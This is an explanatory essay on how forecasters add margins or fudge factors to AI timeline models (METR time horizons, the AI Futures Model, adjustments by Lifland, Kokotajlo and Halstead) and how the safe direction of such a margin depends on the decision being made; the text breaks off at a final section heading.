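# Are Conservative Fudge Factors in AI Forecasts Actually Conservative?

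## What a margin is and what "conservative" can mean

A forecaster's model predicts that AI will be able to take over all of a company's programming in mid-2028. The forecaster publishes mid-2029 instead, to be careful, which raises the question of whom the extra year protects.

The extra year is a margin, or fudge factor, which is an adjustment someone makes by judgement to a model's inputs or output to allow for possible errors in the model. The model's raw output is 2028, and the adjusted forecast is 2029. Other fields use margins too. The earliest known explicit safety factors in engineering date from the 1860s, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*, and toxicologists, epidemiologists and climate scientists have their own versions. People in these fields often describe the adjusted figure as conservative, which suggests that the adjustment makes someone safer.

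It is less clear whom an extra year on the AI date protects. A forecaster looks foolish if the date passes without the event, so a later date protects the forecaster's reputation. It doesn't protect a security team that has to finish its work before the AI arrives, because if the raw output was right, a team that planned around the later date would finish a year late.

### Two kinds of doubt about a model

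A model here is a set of rules that turns some numbers into others. Its parameters are the numbers the modeller has to set, such as a growth rate. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values of these parameters, while structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right form.

Suppose someone measures a quantity once a year, gets 10, 11 and 12.1, and wants to know when it will reach 50. A straight line that starts at 10 and rises by 1.05 a year passes within 0.05 of every point and reaches 50 in year 38. A curve that starts at 10 and grows by 10% a year also fits the points, but reaches 50 in year 17. If the measurements are only accurate to the nearest 0.1, they aren't precise enough to show which is right.

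Suppose the forecaster has picked the line and wants to account for uncertainty. Trying slopes from 1.0 to 1.1 moves the answer between year 36 and year 40. That range excludes year 17, even though it looks reasonably wide. To reach 50 by year 17, the line would have to rise by about 2.35 a year, which would have put the third measurement at 14.7. Choosing the slope carefully therefore can't make up for choosing the wrong shape.

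Engineers have the same problem. *Safety Factors* lists five sources of failure that safety factors compensate for: higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, imperfect theory of the failure mechanism, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error in design or calculation. The entry classes the first two as variability and the rest as genuine uncertainty. Imperfect theory and unknown mechanisms are forms of structural uncertainty. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, call safety factors indispensable for dangers that can't be given a meaningful probability. This is probably the best argument for margins in AI forecasting too, because a forecaster may have good reason to suspect that a model has the wrong structure without being able to specify the right one.

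### What AI forecasts measure

Many AI forecasts start from the time horizon, which is measured by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an AI agent succeeds with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of successful attempts. It runs the AI on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

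A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI can work alone. On tasks it can do, the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. METR gives the example of an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

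Time horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

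Forecasters mostly care about the trend, which they express as a doubling time (the time a growing quantity takes to double). METR's long-run figure for time horizons is six to seven months. Small differences in doubling time matter a lot, because a horizon that doubles every seven months grows about elevenfold in two years, while one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold.

The trend is also more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through METR's analysis. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the growth rate. METR may have had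 stronger people attempting the harder tasks, a bias that could still change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for it.

To get from a trend to a date, a forecaster also needs a milestone. A common one is the Automated Coder, defined by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Because the definition is about what a company would prefer, AI can reach the milestone without any company laying anyone off.

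Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubt that any finite horizon does. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work.

Structural uncertainty is large in these forecasts. The AI Futures Project's model contains a number that controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before. If each doubling is easier, growth is superexponential, meaning that the doubling time keeps shrinking. METR notes that changing this number can move the forecast arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to estimate it. Although the number is formally a parameter, it sets the shape of the curve, so uncertainty about it is structural, like uncertainty about the choice between the line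 and the curve above.

METR assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption, refitted the results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

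### Medians and percentiles

A careful forecast gives a probability distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, instead of a single number. Percentiles are a short way to describe a distribution. The 20th percentile is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 20% chance of falling below. The median is the 50th percentile, with even odds on either side.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any AI would have by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40, which means a 60% chance of a result between about 15 and 40 hours. The range is lopsided, extending about 9 hours below the median and 16 above it, as often happens with quantities that grow by doubling.

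In a forecast of when an event will happen, the low percentiles are the early dates. A 10th percentile of 2027 means a 10% chance that the event comes before then. These early dates matter most to people who need time to prepare.

### Five forms of margin

Forecasters can put a margin almost anywhere between the first input and the published answer, but most margins take one of these forms:

- Shifting the answer: the past trend implied a time horizon somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra raised the median to 24 because recent growth might be faster.
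- Multiplying a quantity: a forecaster estimates how much computing power a future system will need, then assumes ten times as much.
- Widening a range: Daniel Kokotajlo, in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), kept the model's median date but gave more probability to very early and very late ones.
- Choosing cautious inputs: a forecaster who thinks a doubling time is between four and seven months runs the model with seven.
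- Capping or cutting off outcomes: Brendan Halstead, one of the three people behind the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave each simulated run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum on the climb from Automated Coder to AI that outdoes top experts at nearly everything.

A margin is easy to spot when the forecaster shifts the model's answer and publishes the raw output beside it. A margin from cautious inputs is harder to spot, because the model's raw output already includes it and looks unadjusted.

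Widening a forecast in both directions affects people differently depending on which part of it they plan around. Suppose a forecast has a median of 2031 and a 10th percentile of 2028, and the forecaster keeps the median but widens the forecast until the 10th percentile is 2027. Someone who plans around the median changes nothing, but someone who wants to be ready in nine cases out of ten now has to be ready a year earlier.

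### Three meanings of "conservative"

In AI forecasting, "conservative" usually means that the forecaster has leaned toward the less surprising or less dramatic answer. Cotra used it this way in March 2026, calling the January forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative" because progress had been faster. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) likewise worry that a plain exponential trend is "too conservative". The same post calls for an urgent pause or slowdown in frontier AI development. For readers who share that concern, it is more dangerous to rely on the conservative date.

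METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows what modesty is good for. It makes three assumptions that it labels conservative:

- Growth in capability is never superexponential.
- AI comes ever closer to automating all of AI research and development but never gets there.
- Fast work on the automated tasks cannot make up for slow human work on the rest. If AI handles a fraction *f* of the work, the speedup is therefore at most 1/(1 − *f*), which is twofold at one half and tenfold at nine tenths.

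All three assumptions slow the simulated progress, and the median date for 99% automation still falls in 2032. This makes the forecast a good argument for someone who distrusts faster forecasts because they rely on runaway growth or complete automation. It relies on neither and still predicts very powerful AI within a decade. As a best guess, 2032 is probably late, because the assumptions were meant to answer those doubts rather than to find the most likely date. However, the model also lets computing power substitute for human labour more freely than the AI Futures Project's model does, and METR points out that this makes the date earlier.

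Researchers who study forecasting in general use "conservative" differently. In *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) define a conservative forecast as one consistent with cumulative knowledge about the present and the past. Such a forecast stays close to the status quo unless there is good evidence for leaving it. Their companion article, *Golden Rule of forecasting rearticulated* (2015), presents this as a theory about accuracy, in which conservative forecasts should be less biased. It does not address which kind of error is safer to make. One reply, *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?*, accepted several of their principles but warned that the term "conservative" could lead to misunderstandings.

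Such misunderstandings easily arise in AI because its status quo is rapid growth. A forecaster who expects time horizons to stop doubling next year is making a modest forecast, but also predicting a break from a trend that goes back to 2019. Staying close to the past means expecting the doubling to continue, which leads to very long time horizons within a few years.

In the engineer's sense, a conservative margin is safe for the decision, meaning that it lowers the expected loss from error for someone who has to act. For a beam, the safe direction is seldom in doubt, because extra strength costs money but makes collapse less likely. Moving a forecast date doesn't affect the AI, only when people prepare, so the safe direction depends on who is preparing and for what. A margin can also be a correction. If the forecaster believes that the model leaves out real obstacles, a later date may simply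 be the better estimate, which needn't be justified as caution.

Suppose the model reached the mid-2028 forecast by extending the observed doubling time. A forecaster who wants to be modest moves the date to mid-2029. One who wants to stay close to the status quo leaves it alone, because it already follows the observed trend. The security team needs 18 months to protect the company's models against theft, so its safe adjustment is to an earlier date, perhaps 2027. If the team relies on the modest date instead, it starts work at the beginning of 2028. If the original forecast is right, the Automated Coder then arrives when the team is only six months into the job.

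A software company that plans to stop hiring junior engineers once AI can replace them faces the opposite risk. It will be short of staff if the AI comes later than planned, so the extra year does protect it. How far each of them should move the date depends on how much harm it would suffer if the AI came earlier or later than planned, which in effect determines the percentile of the forecast it should use.

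## Finding the margins in an AI forecast

Before choosing a percentile, a reader needs to know how the forecaster has already adjusted the distribution. A median that includes an extra year for caution means something different from a model's unadjusted median, and many forecasters publish only the final figures. The AI Futures Project publishes its model, each author's results from it and the changes each author then makes, so its forecasts are good examples for learning to find these adjustments. It released the current version of the model, the AI Futures Model, on December 31, 2025.

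### How the model arrives at a date

The model measures AI capability in effective compute, the computing power a developer would need to train an equally capable system with today's methods. Effective compute grows when developers buy more chips or find methods that get more out of each chip, and doubling both the number of chips and the output per chip quadruples it.

The December 2025 version reaches a date in roughly four steps:

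1. It projects the growth of the leading company's chips and research staff, and from these the growth of effective compute.
2. It extends the trend in METR's time horizons, plotted against effective compute, until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder. The forecaster decides how long that is.
3. It lets AI that already does part of the coding speed up research. Effective compute then grows faster, which brings the Automated Coder forward.
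4. After the Automated Coder, it follows research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Taste matters because a company with unlimited coders still has a limited number of chips to run experiments on.

Forecasters call the rise in AI capabilities after the Automated Coder "takeoff". In the model, takeoff ends with superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

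The forecaster gives each parameter a range of values, and a computer runs the model many times, each time drawing new values from those ranges. If 30% of the runs reach the Automated Coder by a certain date, the model's probability of reaching it by then is 30%.

The model has no single raw output because its authors enter different values. In December 2025, its median date for the Automated Coder was 2029 with Daniel Kokotajlo's values and late 2030 with Eli Lifland's. Some of these values are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses, so anyone looking for margins has to search the inputs too.

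### The extra years of December 2025

Lifland moved the median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly for two reasons. First, the model might contain errors nobody had found. Second, it assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms, and Lifland suspected that data would slow progress a little more than this assumption implies.

Someone could model the process behind the worry about data and replace that part of the margin with a calculation. The allowance for unknown errors can't be calculated this way, so its size has to come from experience. Lifland had some from the model behind *AI 2027*, having moved the median for a slightly more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder, from December 2028 to 2030 and later been glad of the change. Lifland wanted a smaller allowance this time because the new model was better tested. The total shift was still about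 a year and a half, much like the earlier one. Part of it was for data, so the allowance for unknown errors may well have shrunk, but the dates alone don't show by how much.

Lifland also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Counting from the start of 2026, the adjustments lengthened the wait by about a third at the median and by almost two-thirds at the 90th percentile, making the forecast both later and more spread out. The adjusted 10th percentile was mid-2027, so Lifland still gave a one-in-ten chance that the Automated Coder would arrive within about 18 months.

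Kokotajlo pushed everything back by one year, which put the Automated Coder in 2030, and then gave more probability to both extremes, with about 9% on dramatic developments by the end of 2026 and 6% on no artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do almost everything) even in 2050. One reason was a wish to err on the side of caution, which for Kokotajlo meant longer timelines. This is caution about the claim, and Kokotajlo didn't name a decision that the extra year would make safer.

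The same forecast probably contained a second, unquantified margin. Kokotajlo had private information that pointed to shorter timelines, and expected the next revision to move the date earlier. A forecaster who expects such a change can usually make part of it immediately. Waiting may have left the published date somewhat later than Kokotajlo's evidence supported.

One year is also small compared with the uncertainty about the model's structure. Kokotajlo's version assumes that time horizons grow superexponentially. With a plain exponential and everything else unchanged, the Automated Coder arrived in 2034 instead of 2029. With a plain exponential and the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, it arrived in 2030. A one-year margin covers the shift to 2030 but not the shift to 2034.

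### Adjustments toward a faster takeoff

For takeoff, the same authors adjusted the other way. Lifland raised the chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These change more slowly than software, so Lifland adjusted the three-year figure more. The model also omits the possibility that a company with vast amounts of AI labour would turn to research that needs fewer experiments. Kokotajlo likewise moved probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones.

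Lifland thought that unknown errors would, on balance, make the model's Automated Coder date too early and its takeoff too fast. Allowing for these errors lengthened the Automated Coder forecast, but for takeoff, the known omissions outweighed them and gave specific reasons to expect more speed. So the possibility that the model is wrong doesn't by itself determine which way to adjust a forecast. A reader who saw only the Automated Coder dates would think that these forecasters always lean toward slower progress.

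Brendan Halstead, who published a first set of adjustments in August 2026, changed the simulated takeoffs directly. Each run draws a maximum length for the climb from Automated Coder to AI that outdoes top experts: two years, five years, ten years or no limit, with equal chances. A seven-year climb therefore has an even chance of being shortened, and the cap never affects a climb of less than two years. The cap stands in for the automation of hardware research. Halstead also set a six-month minimum, which lengthens only the very fastest climbs, to allow for research steps that have to happen one after another and that a simple model may miss.

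Together, the cap and the minimum narrow the distribution from both sides. Kokotajlo did the opposite to the Automated Coder dates in December, although both forecasters were allowing for things the model leaves out.

### How the forecasts moved during 2026

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. These starting points were already slightly earlier than the December figures. Much of the change came from the inputs. After METR revised its task suite and measured new models, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively.

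Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one year, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. Getting from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at a steady four months per doubling, this change moves the forecast date about six months earlier, or somewhat less if the doublings speed up. He was updating on evidence, not allowing for error, but the change shows how much a judgement about one input can move a date.

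By August the model could also set the requirement for the Automated Coder from coding uplift or from AI company revenue, and each author chose how to weight the three methods. The AI Futures Project reported that the methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for slightly more confidence than the model gave. Kokotajlo also moved the model's date one month earlier, because events seemed to be running at about 75% of the pace of *AI 2027*, which would bring the Automated Coder in mid-2027. Less than eight months before, Kokotajlo had added a year to the model's date.

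Lifland still adjusted toward later dates, giving the same two reasons as in December. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

Halstead's two cuts are similar in percentage points, but the second is larger in relative terms. It roughly doubles the chance of an arrival after January 2035, from a little over 10% to 20%. The chance of an arrival between the two dates stays at about 20%, so Halstead in effect moved ten percentage points from the years before 2030 to the years after 2035. The change matters most to someone who needs to know whether the Automated Coder might take more than a decade, and makes little difference to someone planning for it in the early 2030s.

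Two of the four reasons for these cuts favored an earlier date. Early results suggested that AI research taste was already close to that of human experts, and Halstead expected more investment in chips than the model assumed. The other two favored a later date. Halstead thought that AI might become limited by how soundly it reasons and how reliably it does what people want, and that unknown factors should push the median later. Only the combined effect has a number, so a reader who disagrees with one of the reasons can't tell how much of the adjustment to undo.

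The August update also clarified how the forecasts treat government action. The project's supplementary material had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as regulation, but the authors had hardly thought about it, and some had assumed the opposite. They have since forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who added two years for regulation to the earlier dates could not have known whether they were counting the same delay twice.

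The forecasts moved much further in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the three, the chance of a speedup that large by then had been less than 4%. All of the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that the milestone would arrive before 2029.

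They reached that result partly by keeping the model and its parameter ranges but discarding the runs that didn't match the observed speedup. Among the remaining runs, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date was later when the runs also had to match an estimate for May 2026, and most of the simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

Filtering has an advantage over a margin because it uses a measurement and anyone can repeat it, but it still involves judgement. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times, so the choice to match 1.7 deserves the same scrutiny as a margin of an extra year. If fewer than one run in 25 survives the filter, the forecast depends heavily on a small part of the model's range that the forecasters had recently thought unlikely.

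### Margins inside the inputs

A reader can find unlabelled margins by comparing each input with the most recent measurement of the same quantity. If the two differ, someone has made a judgement.

Revenue is a clear case. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but the AI Futures Project uses five- to sevenfold as its median for current growth. The project expects a slowdown, and it tries to choose values that allow for influences on revenue that its method leaves out, such as how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers. The lower growth rate is therefore a margin in the full sense. It lengthens the time revenue takes to grow tenfold from 12 months to between 14 and 17.

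Kokotajlo's estimates for coding uplift contain two more margins, which push the forecast in opposite directions. Surveys of Anthropic employees, corrected for one unusually strong model, suggest that the part of the speedup above 1x doubles about every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, in deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. The full model gives an uplift of 32x for an Automated Coder, but Kokotajlo assumed 20x because the model ignores the possibility that AI does coding tasks less efficiently than people.

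In the simplest version of the calculation, which takes uplift from 2x today to 20x, the slower doubling adds about six months and the lower target removes three or four. Both changes are larger than the one month that Kokotajlo openly subtracted from the final date. Kokotajlo explained each choice when making it.

Forecasters may also add a margin without meaning to. If they see the result while choosing the inputs, they may settle on values that give a date they find comfortable. The project's authors acknowledged this danger and tried not to look at results while setting parameters. Lifland made one exception and saw the output of the simple uplift calculation before choosing uplift values for the full model.

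Other choices are part of a model's structure, and there may be no measurement to compare them with. In the AI Futures Model, the share of coding that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 105%. The ceiling is above 100% so that AI can automate all coding at some achievable level of capability. METR's simpler model keeps the share below 100% forever, and METR labels that choice conservative. The 105% ceiling has no such label, though it concerns the same question and favours faster automation. The AI Futures Project reasonably argues that people are unlikely to stay better than AI at some important coding tasks forever.

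Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points to a structural assumption later in the model, which treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outdoes top experts in every field as one more milestone of AI research. People who expect slower progress often dispute this step, because AI may need data from other fields that research inside an AI company can't supply. METR's findings about Anthropic cover only AI research, so they can't settle the dispute. If the sceptics are right, the model needs a delay at this point and has none. Readers can look for missing margins wherever a model moves from something people have measured to something they haven't.

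### Margins inside older forecasts

One version of the model that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 began with the date at which AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and then added time for the remaining gaps between those tasks and real work. The authors had fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, but they replaced the date it gave with one based on their own judgement. The blogger titotal objected to this substitution, among other things, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

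Lifland defended adjusting parameters by intuition. A curve fitted to a few scores can easily mislead, and a forecaster knows things that the scores don't contain. Even so, publishing the model's output with both dates would have answered most of the objection without giving up the judgement.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues more generally that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". This is a good answer to anyone who would do without a model. But readers of the adjusted dates need to know whether a model with intuitive adjustments is better than the same model without them, and the argument doesn't establish that.

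The same model contained assumptions that its authors hadn't noticed. If AI doubled the pace of software research, the model kept the growth of software efficiency doubled indefinitely, as though discoveries never became harder to make. It also left out the computing power that experiments need. When the authors rebuilt the model in December 2025, changes to assumptions like these, along with new parameter values, moved the central estimate for the superhuman coder by three to five years. An allowance for unknown errors has to cover such assumptions, which weren't margins themselves because nobody had chosen them to allow for error.

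The year in a forecast's title can differ from its median without anyone having added a margin. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set *AI 2027* in the year they thought most likely, but clarified in a note that November that their medians were somewhat later. The two differ whenever a distribution has a long tail of late dates. Suppose the chance of arrival is 20% in 2027, 15% in each of the next two years and smaller in every year after that. The most likely year is 2027, but half the probability lies beyond 2029. A reader who sees "2027" in one place and "2030" in another should check whether both are medians before concluding that someone added three years.

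Older forecasts were based on computing power. Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, and its median forecast for transformative AI (AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution) was 2050. The report assumed that a transformative system would need about ten times the brain's estimated computing speed, since engineers' designs may be less efficient than evolution's. A tenfold margin delays the forecast by one year if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and by about two years if it grows threefold.

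A 2023 method from the research institute Epoch AI had an even more explicit fudge factor. As Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains, the method predicts how much scientific text an ideal judge would have to read to tell an AI's writing from a scientist's. More training increases that amount. Once it exceeds the length of a typical scientific paper, the method counts the AI as being as good at science as a person.

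Real judges are slower than ideal ones, so the method multiplies the amount of text an ideal judge needs by a "human slowdown factor". If an ideal judge needs 25 pages and the factor is 10, a real judge needs 250. A higher factor makes the AI look better, so it needs less training to pass and the forecast date comes earlier, even though many people would expect an allowance for human weakness to be cautious.

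Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* bases the size of the factor on an internal poll, with a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th of 290. These figures are guesses, despite their decimal places. The 85th percentile is nearly 30 times the 15th, and Epoch AI calls the parameter perhaps the most subjective in the model. The method's authors described an experiment that could replace the guesses by measuring how slow human judges are, and Convergence Analysis found that the forecast is fairly sensitive to this value.

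### A margin ledger

The simplest way to track the margins is to list each one on its own line, with the value before and after the adjustment, the direction and the reason. If a forecaster gives several reasons for one number, they go on the same line, since nobody can say how much each contributed. "Earlier" and "later" refer to the milestone's date, and "faster" and "slower" to takeoff or capability growth. AC stands for Automated Coder.

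| Forecaster and date | What changed | Before | After | Direction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Changes to the output** | | | | | |
| Lifland, April 2025 | Median for superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2030 | Later | Unknown errors |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Median for AC | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 | Later | Unknown errors, data bottlenecks |
| Lifland, December 2025 | 90th percentile for AC | 2062 | 2085 | Later | No separate reason |
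| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Median for AC | 2029 | 2030 | Later | Caution, among others |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Chance of superintelligence within 3 years of AC | 43% | 60% | Faster | Hardware and economic automation left out |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Median time horizon at end of 2026 | Under 20 hours | 24 hours | Faster | Recent growth may be quicker |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Date of AC | Model's date | One month sooner | Earlier | Pace of events compared with *AI 2027* |
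| Halstead, August 2026 | Chance of AC by January 2030 | 70% | 60% | Later | Model too confident |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Chance of AC by January 2035 | Nearly 90% | 80% | Later | Model too confident |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Longest takeoff | No limit | 2, 5 or 10 years in three-quarters of runs | Faster | Hardware automation left out |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Shortest takeoff | No minimum | 6 months in a quarter of runs | Slower | Steps that must happen in sequence |
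| **Changes to the inputs** | | | | | |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Yearly revenue growth | 10x | 5–7x | Later | Expected slowdown, factors left out |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Doubling time of uplift above 1x | 3.5 months | 5 months | Later | Deference to other researchers |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Uplift at AC | 32x | 20x | Earlier | AI may code less efficiently |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Text a judge needs | Ideal judge's amount | About 53 times as much | Earlier | People judge more slowly |

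## Deciding which error the margin should guard against

The ledger shows which way each margin moves a date. Whether that direction is safe depends on the decision.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point about AI in the Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), with the example of a toll bridge. A cautious revenue forecast assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky thought the same problem applied to AI, where the conservative assumption for a futurist is a takeoff that lasts months or years, but for someone trying to make AI safe it is one that lasts weeks or hours.

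### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose a team must decide in advance when its safeguards will be ready. Let *a* be the loss for each year the safeguards come after the AI, *b* the loss for each year they come before it, and *F* the probability that the AI has arrived by the readiness date.

The team can find the best date by asking whether to postpone readiness by one more day. With probability *F* the AI is already there, and the delay costs a day's worth of *a*. With probability 1 − *F* it isn't, and the delay saves a day's worth of *b*. Postponing is worthwhile as long as the expected saving is larger than the expected cost. *F* rises as the date gets later, so the two eventually balance:

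*a* × *F* = *b* × (1 − *F*), and therefore *F* = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

If being late is nine times as bad as being early, *F* is one tenth, and the team should be ready by the 10th percentile of the forecast. The median is the right date only if both errors are equally bad.

The harm from each year of error doesn't have to be constant. *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) showed that a percentile is the best single figure for a class of loss functions. For example, a year's delay in 2027 could do more harm than one in 2035, and the best figure would still be the 10th percentile if being late remained nine times as harmful as being early. If the loss grows with the square of the error, the best figure is the mean, which can fall well after the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

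The rule also fails if any lateness causes the full damage. If thieves would copy a company's models on the day the AI arrived, being a day late would be as bad as being a year late. The team should then postpone only while the chance that the AI arrives in the next year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, is below the yearly cost of early readiness divided by the loss from theft. If the theft would cost as much as 20 years of early readiness, the limit is roughly 5%.

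### Shifting and widening a forecast

For example, a forecast might follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, with a median of six years from now and a standard deviation of three years. Real AI forecasts are lopsided, but the bell curve keeps the arithmetic simple because its 10th percentile is always 1.28 standard deviations below the median. The forecaster adds a year for caution and may also raise the standard deviation to four years to allow for errors in the model.

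| Years from now | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 2.2 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| One year later | 3.2 | 7.0 | 10.8 |
| One year later and wider | 1.9 | 7.0 | 12.1 |

With the widening, the 10th percentile moves about 0.3 years earlier instead of a year later, even though the median is still a year later. Kokotajlo also widened the forecast in December 2025, so we can't tell from the later median alone how the early dates moved.

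In this example, the combined margin leaves the 16th percentile (one standard deviation below the median) unchanged, moves lower percentiles earlier, and moves higher ones later. The readiness date therefore moves earlier for anyone who loses more than about 5.3 times as much from being late as from being early, and later for everyone else.

Choosing the right percentile matters much more than getting the date exactly right. If the raw output is correct and being late is nine times as bad as being early, a team that plans for the median has an expected loss about 2.3 times as high as one that plans for the 10th percentile. A team that is ready one year after the 10th-percentile date has an expected loss only about 6% above the minimum.

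### Two decisions with opposite risks

If finishing late is nine times as bad as finishing early, the security team with 18 months of work ahead should start about eight months from now based on the raw output. With the extra year and no widening, it would start in 20 months. With the widened forecast, it has to start within five months.

Now suppose a government plans to open retraining centres for programmers who lose their jobs to AI. Each year the centres sit idle before the AI arrives costs $90 million, while each year without them after it arrives costs $10 million in extra benefits. The rule now gives the 90th percentile, which is almost ten years away in the raw output. An extra year protects this government against paying for empty centres but exposes the security team to theft.

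Some choices are yes-or-no and involve no readiness date. National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* describes Talbot Page's 1978 analysis of environmental risks, which compared the loss from wrongly judging a substance safe with the loss from wrongly judging it dangerous. If the first loss is nine times the second, regulators minimise the expected loss by acting whenever the probability of danger exceeds 10%, the same fraction as before. Page thought that a reasonable doubt about safety could be enough to justify acting against substances such as food colourings, whose benefits people can easily give up. The argument is weaker where a precaution means giving up something valuable.

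Adjusting a probability changes a yes-or-no decision only if the adjustment crosses this threshold. Lifland and colleagues reported that Halstead lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. That cut makes no difference to someone who would act at 10%. It matters only if the threshold lies between 60% and 70%, which means that acting unnecessarily is about 1.5 to 2.3 times as bad as failing to act when action is needed.

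The cost-ratio rule limits which unlikely outcomes are worth preparing for, since planning for a one-in-a-thousand early arrival makes sense only if being late is about a thousand times as bad as being early. Yudkowsky conceded that engineers can make their assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* warns against confusing forecasts that sound normal with plans that are robust to uncertainty. A commenter objected that planning for AI that invents nanotechnology was like worrying that a bridge will make its traffic a million times faster. The post's author replied that people only needed to take seriously the dangers to which they themselves gave around a one-in-ten chance, rather than one in a thousand.

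For some projects, the useful figure is the probability that transformative AI arrives before the work has an impact. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord, whose median for transformative AI is 2038, gives the example of a book. A book needs about five years to have an impact, and Ord sees a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time, so the project keeps about 80% of its expected value.

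Ord still wants governments and academics to put more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. But Ord thinks the people already working on AI risk may have gone too far in that direction and neglected projects that take five years or more. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* defended the focus on early arrival, arguing that early arrival is riskier and easier to plan for, since less will have changed by then. Unlike a single team with one deadline, a community can divide its effort between early and late dates.

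### Whether the forecast or the decision should include the caution

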